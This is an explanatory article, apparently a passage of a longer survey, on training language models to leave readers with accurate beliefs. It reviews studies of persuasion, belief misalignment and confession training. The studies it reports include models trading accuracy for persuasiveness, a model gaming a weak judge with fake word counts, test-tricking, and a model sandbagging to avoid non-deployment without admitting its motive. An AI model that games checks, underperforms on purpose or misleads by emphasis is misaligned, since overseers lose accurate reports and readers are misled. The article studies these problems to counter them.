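El and Zou also checked one result with people. Simulated customers had preferred the sales pitches of the Llama model that learned both tasks over the original model's pitches 55.9% of the time. Human participants who compared pairs of pitches chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. At least for sales, training on simulated readers made the messages more appealing to real ones.

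### Persuasion and accuracy with real readers

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured on a much larger scale how much accuracy models lose when they become more persuasive. Their three experiments included 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. An LLM with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

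In one of their methods, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's belief the most. For two open Llama models, this increased the average belief shift by 2.32 points. The smaller model's shift rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

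Models without such training have done little better than chance at predicting whether a single argument will change someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues' forecaster didn't need to be very accurate, since the gains from picking a slightly better reply on every turn add up over a conversation. But choosing replies this way also made the Llama models less truthful, as the table shows.

| Change | Effect on belief shift | Effect on share of accurate claims |
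|---|---|---|
| Llama models: choosing replies by predicted belief change | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Llama models: imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

Instructions had a similar effect. Of the eight persuasion strategies that the researchers tested, telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. It produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

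The likely reason is that models persuade people by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more change in belief, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to penalize false claims without losing much persuasiveness, although the researchers didn't test this.

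### Seeming honest or leaving accurate beliefs

A penalty for false claims wouldn't catch an answer that misleads by tone and emphasis. In this made-up example, a shopkeeper asks a chatbot about a coffee machine, and 30% of these machines break down within a year. The chatbot could give either of two answers:

- Answer A: "About three in ten of these break down in the first year."
- Answer B: "I'll be straight with you, no machine is perfect and some of these do break down. Most get through the first year without trouble, though."

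Both answers are true. Suppose readers of each answer rate its honesty from 1 to 7 and then estimate how often the machine breaks down.

| | Honesty rating | Readers' average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 28% | 2 points |
| Answer B | 6 | 8% | 22 points |

Rewarding answers that seem honest will train the model to favor B, because readers like B's candid tone, while rewarding answers that leave readers with accurate beliefs will train it to favor A.

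The developer could also reward a mixture, such as the honesty rating minus $\lambda$ times the error. Answer A then scores $5 - 2\lambda$ and Answer B scores $6 - 22\lambda$, so A scores higher only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.05. Above that value, the penalty for B's 20 extra points of error outweighs its one-point lead in perceived honesty.

A reward for accurate beliefs should also score each reader separately, because errors in opposite directions cancel out when beliefs are averaged. If half of A's readers believed 10% and the other half 46%, their average belief would still be 28%, but they would be wrong by 18 points on average.

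Either reward encourages the model to learn what readers will conclude. A model that can't predict that B leaves people believing 8% might choose B without intending to mislead anyone.

Earlier work found that training a model on approval can raise approval without raising correctness. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can harm people who take the model's advice. They trained two versions of a small Llama model to advise shoppers, who were played by another LLM. One version learned from ratings the shoppers gave at the end of the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after finding out, for example, whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed.

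The researchers then had 200 people use one of the two chatbots to shop for a product with a particular feature. *Utility* was −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a product with it, depending on the price.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | Rating afterwards | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
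| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

(The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.)

Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, although the first left people worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. This resembles the choice between A and B, except that Liang and colleagues rewarded good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs. The two can differ, since someone might buy a television that suits them while believing something false about it.

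### Training against false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues came closer to rewarding accurate beliefs. They represent what a conversation is about as a list of facts, each either true (1) or false (0), such as whether a house has a garage. If $\phi$ is the list of correct values, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before the conversation and after the speaker's $n$ replies, then

$$\text{belief misalignment} = \frac{\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1}{n}.$$

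When every belief is a yes or no, $\lVert \phi - b \rVert_1$ is the number of facts the listener has wrong. If a buyer starts out wrong about one fact and is wrong about three after four replies, the score is $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$. A negative score means the listener ended up closer to the truth.

This measure can detect deception that contains no false statement. If a buyer asks whether the neighborhood is quiet, and the seller answers by praising the bakery nearby, the buyer may wrongly conclude that it is. However, the measure counts only *changes* in belief. If the shopkeeper already thought that 8% of the coffee machines break down, Answer B would score zero, although it leaves a false belief in place. (It would still score worse than Answer A, because the shopkeeper's starting error is the same for both.)

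To compare this measure with others, the researchers had pairs of LLMs hold four kinds of conversation. One LLM sold a house viewing, gave nutrition advice, raised money for charity or bargained over objects, while the other played a trusting listener. An LLM also estimated what the listener believed. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the conversations.

| Measure | Correlation with people's ratings of deception |
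|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Total change in beliefs, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Share of replies that an LLM called deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of replies with false information | 0.61 |
| An LLM's rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

Belief misalignment matched people's judgments most closely. Its lead over the second-closest measure could easily be due to chance, since there were only 60 conversations. But both measures based on the listener's beliefs did better than all three based on the speaker's words.

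The researchers then trained a small Llama model to sell house viewings and rewarded it for keeping belief misalignment low. They rescaled the scores in this table to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before the researchers' training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, standard chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
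| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, imitating a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the model's belief misalignment from 0.42 to 0.11, well below the scores of much larger models instructed to be truthful. Success at the task fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues say there was no significant loss of performance. Some loss is to be expected, because a seller who stops misleading buyers will attract fewer of them. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations cut belief misalignment by about 40% without changing its success at the task.

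A rescaled score of 0.42 doesn't necessarily mean that the model misled its buyers before this training. The original scores for house viewings mostly ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers simply stretched that range to run from 0 to 1, a buyer whose beliefs became neither more nor less accurate would score 0.67, and a score of 0.42 would mean that the original model already left buyers better informed than they had been. In that case, training made a somewhat informative seller much more informative, which is still a good result but different from making a deceptive seller honest.

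A more important limit is that all of these beliefs belonged to a simulated buyer. The model learned to inform a buyer that took almost everything it was told at face value, and real buyers are more suspicious of people selling houses.

### Cost and gaming

One objection to rewarding models for giving readers accurate beliefs is the expense. A company gets thumbs-up ratings for free, but to score answers by what readers believe, it has to find out the truth and then question readers, for thousands of answers. For some questions, such as whether to sign a lease, it may be years before anyone knows the truth.

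Software can replace most of the human readers during training. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes training a model to write long answers that help a reader make accurate forecasts. During training, the reader is a small neural network that takes in the text and gives a probability for each possible answer to a related question. The paper argues that this kind of reading isn't very hard. If a text gives an outcome a 30% chance, the network only needs to extract the number.

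When the truth depends on future events, a developer can simulate them. In training their chatbot, Liang and colleagues used an LLM to simulate what would happen after each purchase, and showed the result to the simulated shopper before asking for a rating. They argue that although the simulation might be wrong, the chatbot can't gain anything by raising false hopes, because what it says about a television doesn't affect whether the simulated television has the right resolution.

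But an LLM reader may be easy to exploit. Moore and colleagues found that repeating a claim swayed a plain LLM reader more than real arguments did. A model trained to inform such a reader might learn to state the breakdown rate ten times, and score well for an answer that people find unbearable. *Linguistic Calibration* guards against this with the usual penalty for straying too far from the original model. Developers can also periodically compare the LLM reader's reactions with people's, and replace it when the two disagree. El and Zou's comparison of sales pitches took 925 human judgments, which is a small expense compared with training a large model.

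A model could also game a reward based on perfectly measured human beliefs. If it learns that developers always ask readers about a product's breakdown rate, it might report that rate accurately but leave readers with a false idea of the warranty. Developers can make this harder by choosing the questions at random from a large set after the model has answered.

Cases where a lie produces the most accurate beliefs are harder to deal with. Suppose 30% of the machines break down, and readers habitually halve any risk they read about. They will believe the true figure only if the chatbot says 60%, so a reward for accurate beliefs alone would teach it to say that. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a seller falsely calls a small house big and the buyer correctly concludes that it has many bedrooms.

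Developers would therefore need a second condition, that the model believes what it says. They could check this with a method like the one in MASK. The chatbot could still help readers who discount risks by telling them, "It really is 30%, and people tend to underestimate it." A reward based only on what readers end up believing would also allow the chatbot to frighten or bully them into a correct belief, so developers would have to rule that out separately.

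### Training models to confess

Another approach leaves the reward for the answer unchanged and trains the model to report the answer's faults afterwards. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on this. After answering, the model writes a *confession* that lists what a good answer should have done, judges whether the answer did each of these things, and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls. An LLM judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn more by admitting it.

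Barak and colleagues argue that telling this judge the truth is usually easier than fooling it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests then earns more reward on average. Denying this in the confession might also work half the time. But if the model admits it and points to the line of code that does the trick, the judge will probably accept the confession more than half the time, so confessing earns more reward than denying.

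An experiment tested this by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

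A follow-up examined models' confessions in situations unlike those in training. When a model had misbehaved, training made its confession more likely to report both the misbehavior and that the answer had failed as a result. When it hadn't, training changed little because most confessions were already accurate.

Results seemed to get worse on one test, which concerned *sandbagging*, or doing badly on purpose. The model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

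This exception matters because a model needs different kinds of self-knowledge to report what it did and why it did it. A model can confess that a sentence has the wrong number of words just by reading its answer carefully, which another model could do equally well. But to confess that it answered wrongly *in order to* stay below a limit, it has to report on its internal state, and its answer alone won't show whether that report is true.

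A model needs an outward self-model to confess that Answer B will leave people thinking that only 8% of the coffee machines break down. Without one, it can write a sincere confession that leaves out the main problem. Barak and colleagues report that models fail to confess more often when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose, so confession training may be least useful for misleading answers that the model didn't know were misleading. Developers could address this by having the model state in every confession what readers will probably conclude from the answer, and by checking a sample of these predictions against what real readers conclude.

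Confessions also don't prevent the misbehavior they report, and their fixed format may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues also compared them with a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. In many tests, a monitor looking for particular influences on an answer did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though the confession helped in a few. Many of these tests didn't involve wrongdoing, which confessions are meant to report.

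A model may also have an advantage in confessing to its own misbehavior, because it can draw on its activations from when it wrote the answer and an outside model can't. Barak and colleagues ask whether this makes its confessions more accurate, but they haven't yet tested it. Cross-rating would test it by having two models report misbehavior in each other's answers as well as their own. If they were equally accurate on both, developers could give the job to a separate model, which would have no misbehavior of its own to hide.
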